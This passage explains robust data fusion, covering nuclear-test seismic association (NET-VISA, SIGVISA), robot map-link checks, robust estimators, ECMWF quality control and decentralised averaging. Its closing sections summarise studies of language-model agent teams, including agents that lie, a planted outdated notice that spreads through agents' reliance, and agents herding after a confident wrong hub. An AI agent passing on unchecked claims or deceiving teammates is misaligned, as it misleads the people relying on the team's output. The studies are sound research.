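| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, was certified in October 2026, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Its builders had to bring in about 8 tons of equipment by sea.

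Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show where and when something released energy, and radionuclide stations can detect material from a nuclear explosion if any reaches the air. Most of the matching problem concerns the first three types, above all the seismic stations.

At the data centre in Vienna, software first processes each station's signal separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a long one, and records an arrival when the ratio exceeds a threshold. It then measures the arrival's time, strength, direction and slowness, which depends on how steeply the wave came up and so indicates how far it has travelled. The software also assigns a tentative phase, meaning the type of wave and its path through the Earth.

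The network records many thousands of arrivals a day, and as many as 90% of them are false. One earthquake can also produce many phases at one station.

### Building events from the bottom up

Since 2001, the data centre has used a 1990s program called Global Association (GA) to match arrivals. The program divides the Earth into cells and, for each cell, groups the arrivals that could have come from an event there. It then applies a large set of rules to resolve overlaps between groups and discard implausible groups. It locates each event by minimising the squared differences between observed and predicted values for the arrivals in its group.

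This approach has two weaknesses. GA can't change a phase label once an early stage of processing has settled it. It also locates an event using only the stations that recorded it, although a nearby station that recorded nothing is evidence too. When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, the automated system missed nearly a third of the events in the range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so human analysts had to correct the list.

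### NET-VISA's search for the best explanation

NET-VISA works in the opposite direction. It starts from a model of how events and noise produce arrivals, and searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. Write $e$ for the set of events, $\Lambda$ for the arrivals they caused, $\xi$ for false arrivals, and $\eta$ for coda arrivals, which are extra triggers in the tail of an earlier signal. The model is

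$$P(e,\Lambda,\xi,\eta)=P(e)\;P(\Lambda\mid e)\;P(\xi)\;P(\eta\mid\Lambda,\xi)$$

with the condition that every recorded arrival belongs to exactly one of the three groups.

The first factor, $P(e)$, is the prior. Its rate is about 4.6 events an hour worldwide, with a tenth as many events for each extra unit of magnitude. The prior for location comes almost entirely from where past events occurred, but 0.1% of it is spread evenly over the globe because someone could set off a bomb anywhere.

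The second factor covers 14 phases at each of about 120 seismic stations. It includes the probability that the station detects the phase, which depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. It also includes the probability of the time, direction, slowness, strength and label that the station measured. Arora and colleagues found that extreme timing errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, so they used a distribution with heavier tails. As a result, one very late arrival distorts the location less.

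The last two factors describe noise. Each station has its own rate of false arrivals. The model treats coda arrivals separately because they resemble the signal that set them off and make up as many as half of all arrivals. Without this part of the model, the program would infer events that never happened to explain them.

To decide whether an event belongs in the list, the program compares the world with it and the world without it. In simplified notation, the event's score is

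$$S(e)=P(e)\prod_{\text{stations, phases}}\begin{cases}1-d & \text{if nothing arrived}\\[4pt] d\;\dfrac{p(\text{arrival}\mid e)}{p(\text{arrival}\mid\text{noise})} & \text{if an arrival is matched to } e\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the probability that the station would detect that phase from such an event. The program keeps the event if the score is above 1.

Suppose the prior gives an event a starting score of 0.001. Three stations each had an 80% chance of detecting the event, and each recorded an arrival that fits the event 20 times better than it fits noise. Each station multiplies the score by 0.8 × 20 = 16, which brings it to 4.1, so the program keeps the event. But if a fourth station had a 90% chance of detecting the event and recorded nothing, the score is multiplied by 0.1 and falls to 0.41, so the program deletes the event.

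The program can't try every combination, so it improves one explanation step by step. It starts by treating all arrivals as noise. It then takes each arrival as a possible first wave from an event, uses the slowness and direction to work out where that event would have been, and tests nearby locations. Next, it repeatedly reassigns arrivals to whichever event explains them best, so it can correct early mismatches, and moves each event to the best of 100 random points around it. Finally, it deletes events that score below 1.

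### One wrong match near New Zealand

One weak event north-east of New Zealand shows how much a single match can affect an event's estimated location. The analysts located it from arrivals at one station in New Zealand and two in Australia. NET-VISA used arrivals at the same three stations, but GA used the two Australian arrivals and took its third from a different station. By the published coordinates, NET-VISA placed the event about 250 kilometres from the analysts' location, and GA placed it almost 700 kilometres away.

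GA would not have accepted the New Zealand arrival, because its rules allow that type of wave only if the same station also detected a faster one. The faster wave did arrive, but the automatic detector missed it, and an analyst later added it by hand. NET-VISA allows for such misses.

NET-VISA's own error has a different cause. The probability of the event's location had two peaks, one of them near the analysts' answer. The program outputs only its best explanation, so it reported the higher peak, and a reader of its list wouldn't know there was a second candidate.

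### How much NET-VISA improved the list

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data that they had not used to fit the model. GA found 69.7% of the 832 events on the analysts' list for that week, and NET-VISA found 88.5%. The number of missed events therefore fell from about 252 to 96, with no increase in false events. The average location error was nearly the same, at 99 kilometres for GA and 97 for NET-VISA.

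The gain was largest where evidence was scarce. When all the detecting stations were on one side of an event, NET-VISA found 77% of events and GA found 49%. NET-VISA did worse than GA on events more than 400 kilometres deep, perhaps because it assumed that all depths were equally likely, but there were only 31 such events. NET-VISA also had a small advantage because it could start building an event from an auxiliary station's arrival, which GA can't do.

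The analysts' list is an imperfect standard because analysts start from GA's output and can miss events, so Arora and colleagues also checked against lists from denser regional networks. One list, for the continental United States, had 132 events. The analysts had found 4 of them and NET-VISA found 19.

A prior based on past earthquakes could hide a bomb test in a quiet region. The prior makes little difference for a well-recorded explosion, but it matters much more for weak events. North Korea's 2013 test scored about 820 on a logarithmic scale, including about −13 from the location prior. The event near New Zealand scored only 16 on the same scale.

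### What the data centre runs today

CTBTO has been slow to replace GA. Since January 2018, its analysts have reviewed GA's list first and then looked at additional events from NET-VISA. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the final reviewed list, and GA found 70%. More than half of the events each program reported were not in that list.

In 2025 a CTBTO working group approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts. CTBTO says it plans to replace the existing program with NET-VISA in provisional operations, but it is unclear whether the data centre has switched yet.

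Ali and Alamneh, in a poster covering events up to the end of 2024, report that analysts still scan the waveforms because automatic processing creates false associations and misses valid events. In 2023, analysts added by hand about a fifth of the events in their fuller list.

### Skipping the detections

NET-VISA can only use arrivals that crossed a station's threshold. Suppose a weak event reaches ten stations with a signal 1.5 times the typical noise at each, and a station reports only what exceeds 3 times the noise. Each station then has about a 7% chance of reporting it. Forming an event usually requires at least three stations to report it, and the chance of that is about 2.5%. Yet if the ten raw signals could be aligned and added, the combined signal would be 4.7 times the typical noise in the sum, making the event easy to detect.

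Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, therefore model the waveforms themselves. Their system, SIGVISA, keeps the idea of a prior over events but replaces the model of arrivals with one of the whole signal at each station $j$:

$$s_j(t)=\sum_{i,k} g(t;\theta_{ijk})\;m(t-\tau_{ijk};w_{ijk})+\text{noise}_j(t)$$

The sum runs over events $i$ and phases $k$. The envelope $g$, whose shape is given by $\theta$, describes how the shaking builds up and dies away. The modulation $m$ describes the wiggles within that envelope, starting at the arrival time $\tau$, and the numbers $w$ specify them for the first 20 seconds.

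The rock between a source and a station hardly changes, so two events in nearly the same place produce nearly the same wiggles, as Moore and Russell show with recordings of five events at North Korea's nuclear test site. SIGVISA predicts $w$ from past events nearby, so it can recognise a repeat even from one station. Where there are none, it relies on the envelope and timing, much as other systems do.

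Moore and Russell tested SIGVISA on two weeks of data from the western United States after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Nevada in 2008. They compared each system's output with a reference list compiled from many more instruments than the treaty network has.

| Source of the list | Share of reference events found | Share of listed events that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 6.4% | 51% |
| NET-VISA | 7.3% | 54.7% |
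| Analysts | 9% | nearly 100% |
| SIGVISA, matched to GA's precision | 19.3% | 51% |
| SIGVISA, most sensitive setting | 33% | 14% |

SIGVISA found three times as many events as GA at the same precision, and its average location error was about a quarter as large. But the test suited SIGVISA well, because most of the events were aftershocks and it had trained on other events in the region, including the first six hours of aftershocks. Of 24 events with no earlier event within 50 kilometres, it found six, the same number as GA at equal precision. At its most sensitive setting, it also found six that all the other systems had missed, but it reported many more false events.

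For monitoring a test ban, SIGVISA's advantage is therefore greatest at a known test site and much smaller for a first test somewhere new. It also needs a lot of computing power, since processing the two weeks of data from one region took 48 hours on 840 processor cores. The data centre doesn't use SIGVISA to produce its lists, but for special investigations it is preparing software that compares new waveforms with those of past events.

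### Robots that mistake one door for another

Several robots mapping a building together have to match places rather than events. Each robot measures its own movements and builds a map in its own coordinates. To join two maps, the combiner needs links, which are claims that a place in one map is the same as a place in the other. Robots usually propose links by comparing camera images or laser scans, so two doors that look alike can produce a false link.

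Suppose robots A and B drive along the same corridor and measure their progress in steps of 10 metres, each with a typical error of 10 centimetres. One link correctly matches A's 10-metre mark to B's 40-metre mark, and another falsely matches A's 90-metre mark to B's 60-metre mark. Between the linked marks, A measured 80 metres and B measured 20, so their maps differ by 60 metres.

Mapping software usually chooses the layout that minimises the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance. If the links also have a typical error of 10 centimetres, the software spreads the 60-metre discrepancy evenly over A's eight steps, B's two steps and the two links, at 5 metres each. A's 80 metres of corridor shrink to 40, and B's 20 metres stretch to 30. Every step in that part of the map is wrong by half its length, although all the robots' own measurements were good.

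Checking the links against each other can prevent this. Suppose another correct link joins A's 50-metre mark to B's 80-metre mark. A round trip can start at A's end of the first link, cross to B's map, follow B's path to the new link, cross back and return along A's path. The trip goes 40 metres out and 40 metres back, so the two links agree. The same trip using the false link ends 60 metres from its starting point, although the expected error is only about 35 centimetres.

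In 2018 Joshua Mangelson and colleagues turned this test into a method called pairwise consistency maximization. It checks every pair of links and keeps the largest group in which all the links agree with each other. In the corridor, that group contains the two correct links, so the method discards the false one before it can distort the map. Some systems instead keep all the links and use a robust loss function to limit how much a badly fitting one can affect the map.

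With only one correct link and one false one, the check can show that they conflict but not which is wrong. The check is also less reliable over long journeys because the robots' own errors accumulate. After 10 kilometres of such steps, the typical error is about 3 metres, so the check could no longer distinguish between two doors 3 metres apart.

The method also assumes that false links are inconsistent with each other. In a tower with identical floors, a robot on the second floor and another on the third could match dozens of doors, and all the false links would imply the same wrong alignment. The largest consistent group of links would then be false, for the same reason that the two observers with the same faulty field guide outvoted the one who was usually right. Matching more doors would only enlarge the false group, but a barometer on each robot could show that they were on different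 floors.

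## How robust aggregation differs from averaging

Some reports may be badly wrong even when every report has been matched to the right leopard. Suppose five lookouts give a leopard's distance along the gully, in metres, as 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 50. The mean is 18.04, almost 8 metres from the nearest report. The median, or middle report, is 10.1. Dropping the lowest and highest reports and averaging the other three also gives 10.1.

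A person would cross out the 50. Robust aggregation uses a fixed rule to limit the effect of bad reports, so nobody has to identify them first.

### Breakdown point and influence

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad reports that can push the combined result arbitrarily far. A single bad report can do this to the mean of five reports, or of a million. To do it to the median of five, three reports have to be bad, because with only two bad ones the median can't leave the range of the honest reports. In large groups, the median's breakdown point is one half. (Some textbooks count the largest share that is still harmless instead, so *Robust estimators* gives zero for the mean and two fifths for the median of five.)

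A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the reports at each end and averages the rest. It breaks down once the bad reports at one end outnumber the reports it drops there, so two reports of 50 would be enough in this example. Ruiz-Gazen (2011), in *Robust Statistics*, shows how much the choice of share can matter with a set of 15 values, of which 12 lie between 0.9 and 3.1 and the others are −9.8, 50.9 and 99.1. The mean is 11.0 and the median 2.5. Trimming two values at each end gives 2.2, but trimming 10%, or one and a half values, at each end counts the 50.9 at half weight and gives 4.2.

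The Huber estimator, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, averages small errors and caps large ones. Write $e$ for the difference between a report and the estimate. The combiner chooses the estimate that minimises the sum, over all reports, of

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le c\\[2pt] 2c|e|-c^2 & \text{if } |e|>c\end{cases}$$

If $c$ is very large, this gives the mean, and as $c$ shrinks towards zero, it gives the median. A report's influence on the estimate is the slope of $\rho$, which grows with the error up to $c$ and then stays constant. With $c$ set to 0.4 metres, the report of 50 has no more influence than a report 0.4 metres above the estimate, and the result is 10.15.

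A report's influence is the effect its value has on the result. In the table, the first four reports stay fixed and the fifth can take any value.

| Method | Result with a fifth report of 50 | Where the fifth report can move the result | Bad reports out of five needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.04 | anywhere | 1 |
| Median | 10.1 | 10.0 to 10.1 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 10.1 | 10.0 to 10.1 | 2 |
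| Huber, $c$ = 0.4 | 10.15 | 9.95 to 10.15 | 3 |

Dropping a report doesn't entirely remove its influence. The four good reports average 10.05, but the trimmed mean drops both the highest report, 50, and the lowest, 9.9, and the remaining three average 10.1.

For large groups, Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats influence as a derivative. If $T$ is the combining rule, $F$ is the distribution of honest reports and $\delta_x$ stands for reports that all have the value $x$, then

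$$\text{influence}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

If a small fraction of the reports are bad and all give the value $x$, they shift the mean by that fraction of the distance from $x$ to the mean, which has no limit. When errors follow a bell curve, they shift the median by at most that fraction of 1.25 times the typical error. If lookouts typically err by 20 metres and 1% of the reports are bad, those reports can shift the median by about 25 centimetres.

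Bad reports can still do harm below the breakdown point. If 10% of a large group of these lookouts all report distances that are far too long, the median moves up by about 2.8 metres, and if 40% do, it moves up by about 19 metres. Adding more lookouts doesn't help if the share of bad ones stays the same. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) points out that no rule can bring the error down to zero in this situation, however many reports there are.

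### Observers who claim too much precision

Precision weighting is even more fragile than the plain mean because a bad observer can also lie about its precision. Suppose the four good lookouts each state a typical error of 10 centimetres, a precision of 100. The fifth reports 50 metres and claims a typical error of 1 centimetre, a precision of 10,000. The weighted mean is 48.5 metres, with a calculated typical error of about 1 centimetre.

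The fifth lookout can also do damage with a less conspicuous number. A report of 10.4 with the same claimed precision moves the weighted mean to 10.39, whereas the plain mean would be 10.12. The formula can't react to a strange value because, as *Variational Quality Control* (Holm, 2014) explains, the weights don't depend on the observed value when the combiner assumes bell-curve errors.

Some cautious methods have the same weakness. For a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps only the estimate with the smallest stated variance, so it would adopt the fifth lookout's 50. A median weighted by claimed precision would do the same, because the fifth lookout has 96% of the total weight. The combiner should therefore either cap the precision anyone can claim or estimate each observer's precision from its track record, and then apply a robust rule.

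### What robustness costs

When none of the reports are bad, a robust rule wastes some of the evidence. If errors follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $n$ reports has variance $\sigma^2/n$, while the median has variance of about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$, or 1.57 times as much. A median of 100 reports is therefore about as accurate as a mean of 64, an efficiency of about 64%. If each report has a typical error of 20 metres, combining 100 reports gives a typical error of 2 metres for the mean and 2.5 metres for the median.

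Milder rules lose less efficiency. Under the same conditions, a mean that trims 10% at each end is about 94% efficient, and a Huber estimator with $c$ set to 1.345 times the typical error is about 95% efficient. However, the trimmed mean tolerates fewer bad reports than the median, and the Huber estimator requires a good estimate of the typical error. Robustness does not always reduce efficiency. Ruiz-Gazen notes that the median is twice as efficient as the mean when errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve.

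Averaging works better when errors roughly follow a bell curve and bad reports are rare and not too extreme. If one of 100 lookouts gives a bad report, that report has to be off by roughly 150 metres before the median is more accurate than the mean.

Averaging is also better when the honest values should differ. Suppose ten lookouts each count the gazelles in their own patch, and nine count none while one counts 50. The mean of 5 per patch gives the right total, but the median of 0 implies there are none. With only two reports, the median and the mean are the same, and no rule can identify which report is wrong. None of these rules helps if most of the lookouts have the same faulty rangefinder.

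### Fusing intervals

Some sensors report a range that should contain the true value. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule for combining these ranges that needs no probabilities, only a limit $f$ on how many of the $n$ sensors can be wrong. At least $n-f$ ranges must contain the true value, so the combiner can rule out any value that fewer than $n-f$ ranges contain.

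Four sensors report the intervals [9, 11], [10, 12], [10, 13] and [30, 31], and at most one is wrong. At least three of the intervals must contain the true value, so it lies between 10 and 11. This range is half as wide as the narrowest of the three intervals that agree. The fourth interval doesn't overlap it, so that sensor must be faulty. Averaging the midpoints would have given 15.75, which isn't in any of the four intervals.

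The result widens as the combiner allows for more faults. If two sensors could be wrong, the result would be [10, 12], and if three could be wrong, it would be [9, 31]. If none could be wrong, no value would qualify, which would show that at least one sensor was wrong.

A faulty sensor may also report an interval that is much too wide. Suppose two correct sensors report [9, 11] and [11, 13], and a faulty one reports [0, 100]. If at most one sensor is faulty, at least two intervals must contain the true value, so the result is [9, 13], twice as wide as either correct interval. Adding a fourth, correct sensor that reports [10, 12] narrows the result to that interval. Marzullo proves that the result is never wider than the widest correct interval if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, which means at least four sensors for one fault.

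A small change in one reading can also cause a large change in the rule's result. With intervals [9, 11], [10, 12] and [12, 14] and one fault allowed, the result is [10, 12], because the last two intervals touch at 12. If the third interval starts at 12.01 instead, the result shrinks to [10, 11]. Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier proposed a variant that, with one fault allowed, takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end. This gives [10, 12] in both cases. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a computer proof system to confirm that the results of both rules always contain the true value if the number of faults stays within the limit. Rushby generally prefers the variant because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its result.

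### Many quantities at once

When reports contain several numbers, taking the median of each number separately can produce nonsense. Suppose three lookouts are each certain where the leopard is, but one says the reeds, another the gully and the third the thorn. Each place gets one report of 100% and two of 0%, so the median for every place is 0%, even though every lookout is certain the leopard is in one of the three.

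Small errors in the medians also add up across quantities. If 10% of a large group report values that are far too high for every quantity, each median rises by 0.14 typical errors. That hardly matters for one quantity, but the distance between the combined estimate and the truth grows with the square root of the number of quantities, reaching 1.4 typical errors for 100 quantities and 14 for 10,000.

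The geometric median treats each report as a point in space and chooses the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. Each report pulls on the result with the same strength regardless of its distance, so the breakdown point is one half. For the three lookouts who are each certain of a different place, the geometric median gives each place a probability of one third.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) explains that the geometric median's error can also grow with the square root of the number of quantities. With 10,000 independent quantities, every honest report is about 100 typical errors from the truth because its small errors add up. The honest reports lie in all directions, so their pulls on the median mostly cancel out. If the median moves one typical error away from the truth, each honest report pulls it back with, on average,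 only a hundredth of its full strength. The bad reports can all pull in one direction at full strength, so if they make up 10% of the total, they can move the median by about 11 typical errors.

Another generalisation, the Tukey median, avoids this growth because it is a point close to the middle from every direction. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large problems.

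Since 2016, researchers have found practical methods that do better. One of them, filtering, works even when the bad reports can't be picked out one by one. Suppose the bad 10% are, like the honest reports, 100 typical errors from the truth, but all in the same direction. They shift the mean by 10 typical errors and raise the variance in that direction to about 900 times its normal value, which the combiner can detect. It finds the direction in which the reports vary most, removes or down-weights the reports furthest out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has an abnormal variance. Bad reports that lie in random directions may remain, but they mostly cancel out.

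The guaranteed limit on the remaining error depends on the share of bad reports $\varepsilon$, not on the number of quantities. If we know only that the honest reports' variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this is the best possible bound, apart from the constant. If we know that the honest errors are independent and follow the same bell curve for every quantity, the error can be smaller, close to proportional to $\varepsilon$.

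These methods need a lot of data. For bell-curve errors, the number of reports must be about the number of quantities divided by $\varepsilon^2$, so 10,000 quantities with 10% bad reports would require about a million reports. A handful of lookouts could not use this guarantee. With enough data, the methods can work well. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data.

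They also tolerate fewer bad reports than the median does. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods that repeatedly adjust the reports' weights. None of the four requires knowing how common extreme honest values are. But the guarantees hold only when the share of reports the combiner may discard is below one third, and that share must slightly exceed the share of bad reports. The paper's numerical experiments showed the same threshold. Earlier research had shown that above it, this kind of method can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best solution.

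### Outliers in weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used a Huber-type rule since September 2009. Before that, it typically rejected an observation that differed from a short-range forecast by more than about five standard deviations. It also gave almost no weight to the more doubtful observations that remained, because it assumed that large outliers were mistakes.

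Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, checked this assumption against 18 months of data. After excluding consistently faulty instruments, they found few plain mistakes. Large differences were much more common than under a bell curve, but they became steadily rarer with size, as they would if most outliers contained some real information. A Huber curve fitted the data well. ECMWF therefore began giving outliers less weight and relaxed the limit for outright rejection to about 15 standard deviations.

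In a trial from mid-November to the end of December 2008, the share of land pressure readings that the system rejected outright fell from 0.58% to 0.19%. That let in about 21,000 more readings out of 5.4 million, though many had little weight. Over three months of tests, forecasts improved slightly for Europe and the rest of the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and didn't change for the southern hemisphere.

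The change matters most in extreme weather, when the forecast may be far off. On 27 December 1999, a violent storm called Martin reached France. The old rules rejected most of the pressure readings near its centre, although a later check by hand found all the French readings correct. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the case with the Huber rule, every station had a weight of at least 16%. In the rerun, the storm's centre was further west, in line with the readings, and its pressure was lower.

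The improvement was much smaller for Lothar, a storm that had struck a day earlier. The lowest measured pressure was 962.4 hectopascals. The old system put the minimum at 978.0, and the Huber rule lowered it only to 976.9. A finer computer grid brought it to 974.3, which was still about 12 hectopascals too high.

The relaxed limits also caused a problem. A remote Antarctic station reported pressure every hour with an almost constant error of 18 hectopascals, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. The old rules had rejected nearly all its readings, but in a test of the new system, some barely passed the relaxed limit. Each had only a small weight, but they all had nearly the same error and there were no neighbouring stations to contradict them. Over a few forecast cycles, they pulled the forecast about 8 hectopascals towards the station's false value, which made its later readings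 look more believable.

A separate program for correcting biased stations then removed only half of the error, because the forecast had already shifted toward the biased readings. Tavolato and Isaksen solved this by letting the program correct larger biases, so it could act before the readings influenced the forecast. Capping each report's influence doesn't protect against an observer who repeats the same mistake every hour.

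ECMWF still uses the Huber rule for conventional instruments such as weather balloons, aircraft and ground stations, according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026). The system recalculates the weights as it refines its estimate of the atmosphere's state, so an observation that starts with little weight can gain more if the surrounding data support it.

### The honest outlier

The main objection to robust aggregation is that it assumes honest reports resemble each other. In a large world, the one observer who has seen something new will be an outlier. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) note this problem in teams of AI agents that each hold different evidence.

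Suppose everyone in the camp starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a leopard is in the thorn. Only one of five lookouts can see the thorn, and he spots a leopard there. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, 80% and 10%, the sighting multiplies the odds by eight, so he honestly reports 47%. The other four have learned nothing and still report 10%. The median and the trimmed mean are both 10%, so a camp that uses either one ignores its only evidence. Adding more lookouts who can't see the thorn would make the sighting even easier to ignore.

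No formula can fix this from the five numbers alone, because the numbers would be the same if the thorn watcher had invented the leopard. The combiner can get the extra information it needs in several ways.

The combiner can compare only overlapping claims, taking a median among the lookouts who can see a particular patch and leaving the rest out. The other four lookouts haven't contradicted the thorn watcher. They have only repeated the prior, which would be obvious if they sent likelihoods instead. Observers in a network with no centre can trim their neighbours' reports in a similar way, but they need the same overlap. At least three lookouts have to see each patch to outvote a bad one. Bad reports also can't be assumed to occur at random. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* that an attacker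 targets a system's weak points. A random fault would affect the thorn watcher one time in five, but an attacker would always choose that lookout.

If nobody else can see the thorn, the combiner can test the report against a model of the world that includes the possibility of a lie. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the thorn watcher would report a leopard whether or not one was there. The probability of the report is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84 with a leopard in the thorn and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 without one. The report now multiplies the odds by three instead of eight, and the probability of a leopard rises from 10% to 25%. If baboons beside the thorn are also barking in alarm, which is nine times as probable with a leopard in it, the probability rises to 75%.

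Giving an outlier less weight is better than fully believing it or discarding it, but this depends on the model. During the storm Martin, the readings that disagreed with the forecast were right. Tavolato and Isaksen acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether the reading or the forecast is the outlier.

The combiner can also ask for evidence. The thorn watcher could send a photograph, and an AI agent that has read about a dam release could quote the notice and give the source. Evidence that others can check is more useful than a stated probability, although it may be forged.

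Often the best response to a report is to send another observer. Suppose a second lookout goes to look at the thorn. This lookout is as reliable as the first, and the two lookouts' errors and lies are independent. If the second lookout also reports a leopard, the probability that one is there rises from 25% to 50%. If the second lookout reports nothing there, it falls to 7%. Meteorologists do something similar when they send aircraft to drop instruments into hurricanes. But the leopard may leave before anyone gets there, so the camp may have to act on the 25%. Even at those odds, it would be worth bringing the goats in for the night.

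## Sharing beliefs across a network with no centre

Now suppose the lookouts have no officer to report to, and each can hear only the nearest posts. Robots out of range of a base station are in the same position, as are AI agents that can message only some of their teammates. Each observer has to merge what it hears with what it already believes, then pass on the result.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest method is to average with one's neighbours, over and over. In each round, observer $i$ replaces its estimate $x_i$ with

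$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that observer $i$ gives to observer $j$. Each observer's weights add up to one, and it gives no weight to anyone it can't hear. The statistician Morris DeGroot published this model in 1974.

The estimates converge on a single value if every observer keeps some weight on their own estimate and at least one observer's reports can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Lee and Panagou (2024) state a condition of this kind in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*. The weight on one's own estimate matters because two lookouts who each adopted the other's figure would swap 100 metres and 130 metres forever.

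The final value is a weighted average of the starting estimates. The weights $\nu_j$ are the observers' influences, which add up to one and satisfy

$$\nu_j=\sum_i \nu_i\,w_{ij}$$

An observer gains influence when others listen to it, and gains more when those listeners are influential themselves. If every link works in both directions and each observer averages its own estimate equally with those it hears, an observer's influence is proportional to the number of estimates it averages.

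Suppose a lookout on a hill can hear four others, who can hear only the hill lookout. The hill lookout averages five estimates and the others average two each, 13 in total. The hill lookout therefore has 5/13 of the influence, or 38%, and each of the others has 2/13, or 15%. These shares don't depend on who has the best view of the leopard.

### One honest error

Suppose the leopard is 100 metres away. Four of the lookouts measure the distance correctly, but the one on the hill makes an honest mistake and reads 130.

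| Round | Hill lookout | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 115 |
| 2 | 113.2 | 110.5 |
| 3 | 111.0 | 111.9 |
| Eventually | 111.5 | 111.5 |

By the third round, the five lookouts' estimates are within a metre of each other, and all are at least 11 metres too long. The disagreement that could have exposed the error is gone, so the lookouts should check for outliers before the first exchange. If a second lookout had made the same mistake, the group would have settled at 104.6 metres.

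Adding lookouts around the hill doesn't help much. With a hundred of them, the hill lookout still has about a third of the influence, and the group's estimate is only as accurate as the mean of 8.5 independent readings. However many lookouts join, this layout can't do better than the mean of nine independent readings. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved that a growing group converges on the truth if and only if nobody's influence stays large as the group grows, according to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

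The observers can equalise their influence by choosing weights so that each observer also receives a total weight of one. The hill lookout could give each of the others a weight of one fifth, and each could give it the same. The hill lookout would then keep one fifth for its own reading, and the others would keep four fifths for theirs. All five would reach 106, the plain mean, after one round.

No choice of weights helps with an observer who ignores everyone else's reports. Pirani and colleagues show that if one rangefinder is stuck at 130 and its owner keeps repeating that figure, everyone else's estimate will eventually drift to 130 too.

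### Error cascades among language-model agents

Language-model agents usually exchange claims rather than numbers, and one agent's mistake can become a premise for the others. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a mistake spreads among agents that aren't trying to deceive each other. They tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents. In each, they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents then relied on the notice.

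In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams that included a reviewer. In chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. When all the agents could read each other's messages, it spread to nearly all of them within three steps.

An agent's position also affected how far its errors spread. In two frameworks, a supervisor at the hub exchanged messages with the workers. An error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Apparently the supervisors rarely passed on a worker's mistake. An observer that only averages can't filter errors this way, because it always passes on part of every error.

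Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. An agent that hears the claim from one neighbour adopts it with probability $\beta$, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability $\delta$ in each round. If each agent hears $k$ others, a small error grows at first when $k\beta>\delta$. In the best-fitting version of the model, $\beta$ was between 0.37 and 0.92 and $\delta$ was at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim. Because the researchers planted the error in the first agent's instructions, the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they start.

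Liu and colleagues gave 24 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one clue each to a shared problem and put a confident but wrong agent at the hub. When each agent saw only the messages of its most prominent peers, the group followed the hub. Showing messages from many peers raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. When agents saw messages from only a few peers, discounting sources that were already getting a lot of attention raised accuracy from 10% to 61% over several rounds. The researchers decided what each agent could read, so the experiment doesn't show how selectively agents read when they have the choice.

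An agent's prominent position can also help the group. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, each of 50 agents had to choose a colour different from its neighbours'. Placing the stronger models at the centre instead of the edge avoided about 11 conflicts.

Herding can happen without a hub. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on music charts, using 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

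Seeing the counts shifted every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. The shift was about four times as large as among the people in the original experiment, and nine times as large when the songs were in random order. The agents' cascades were also less likely to self-correct. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

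The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics. There is also no right answer when judging a song, so the experiment measures how much agents copy each other but not how often copying leads them to believe something false.

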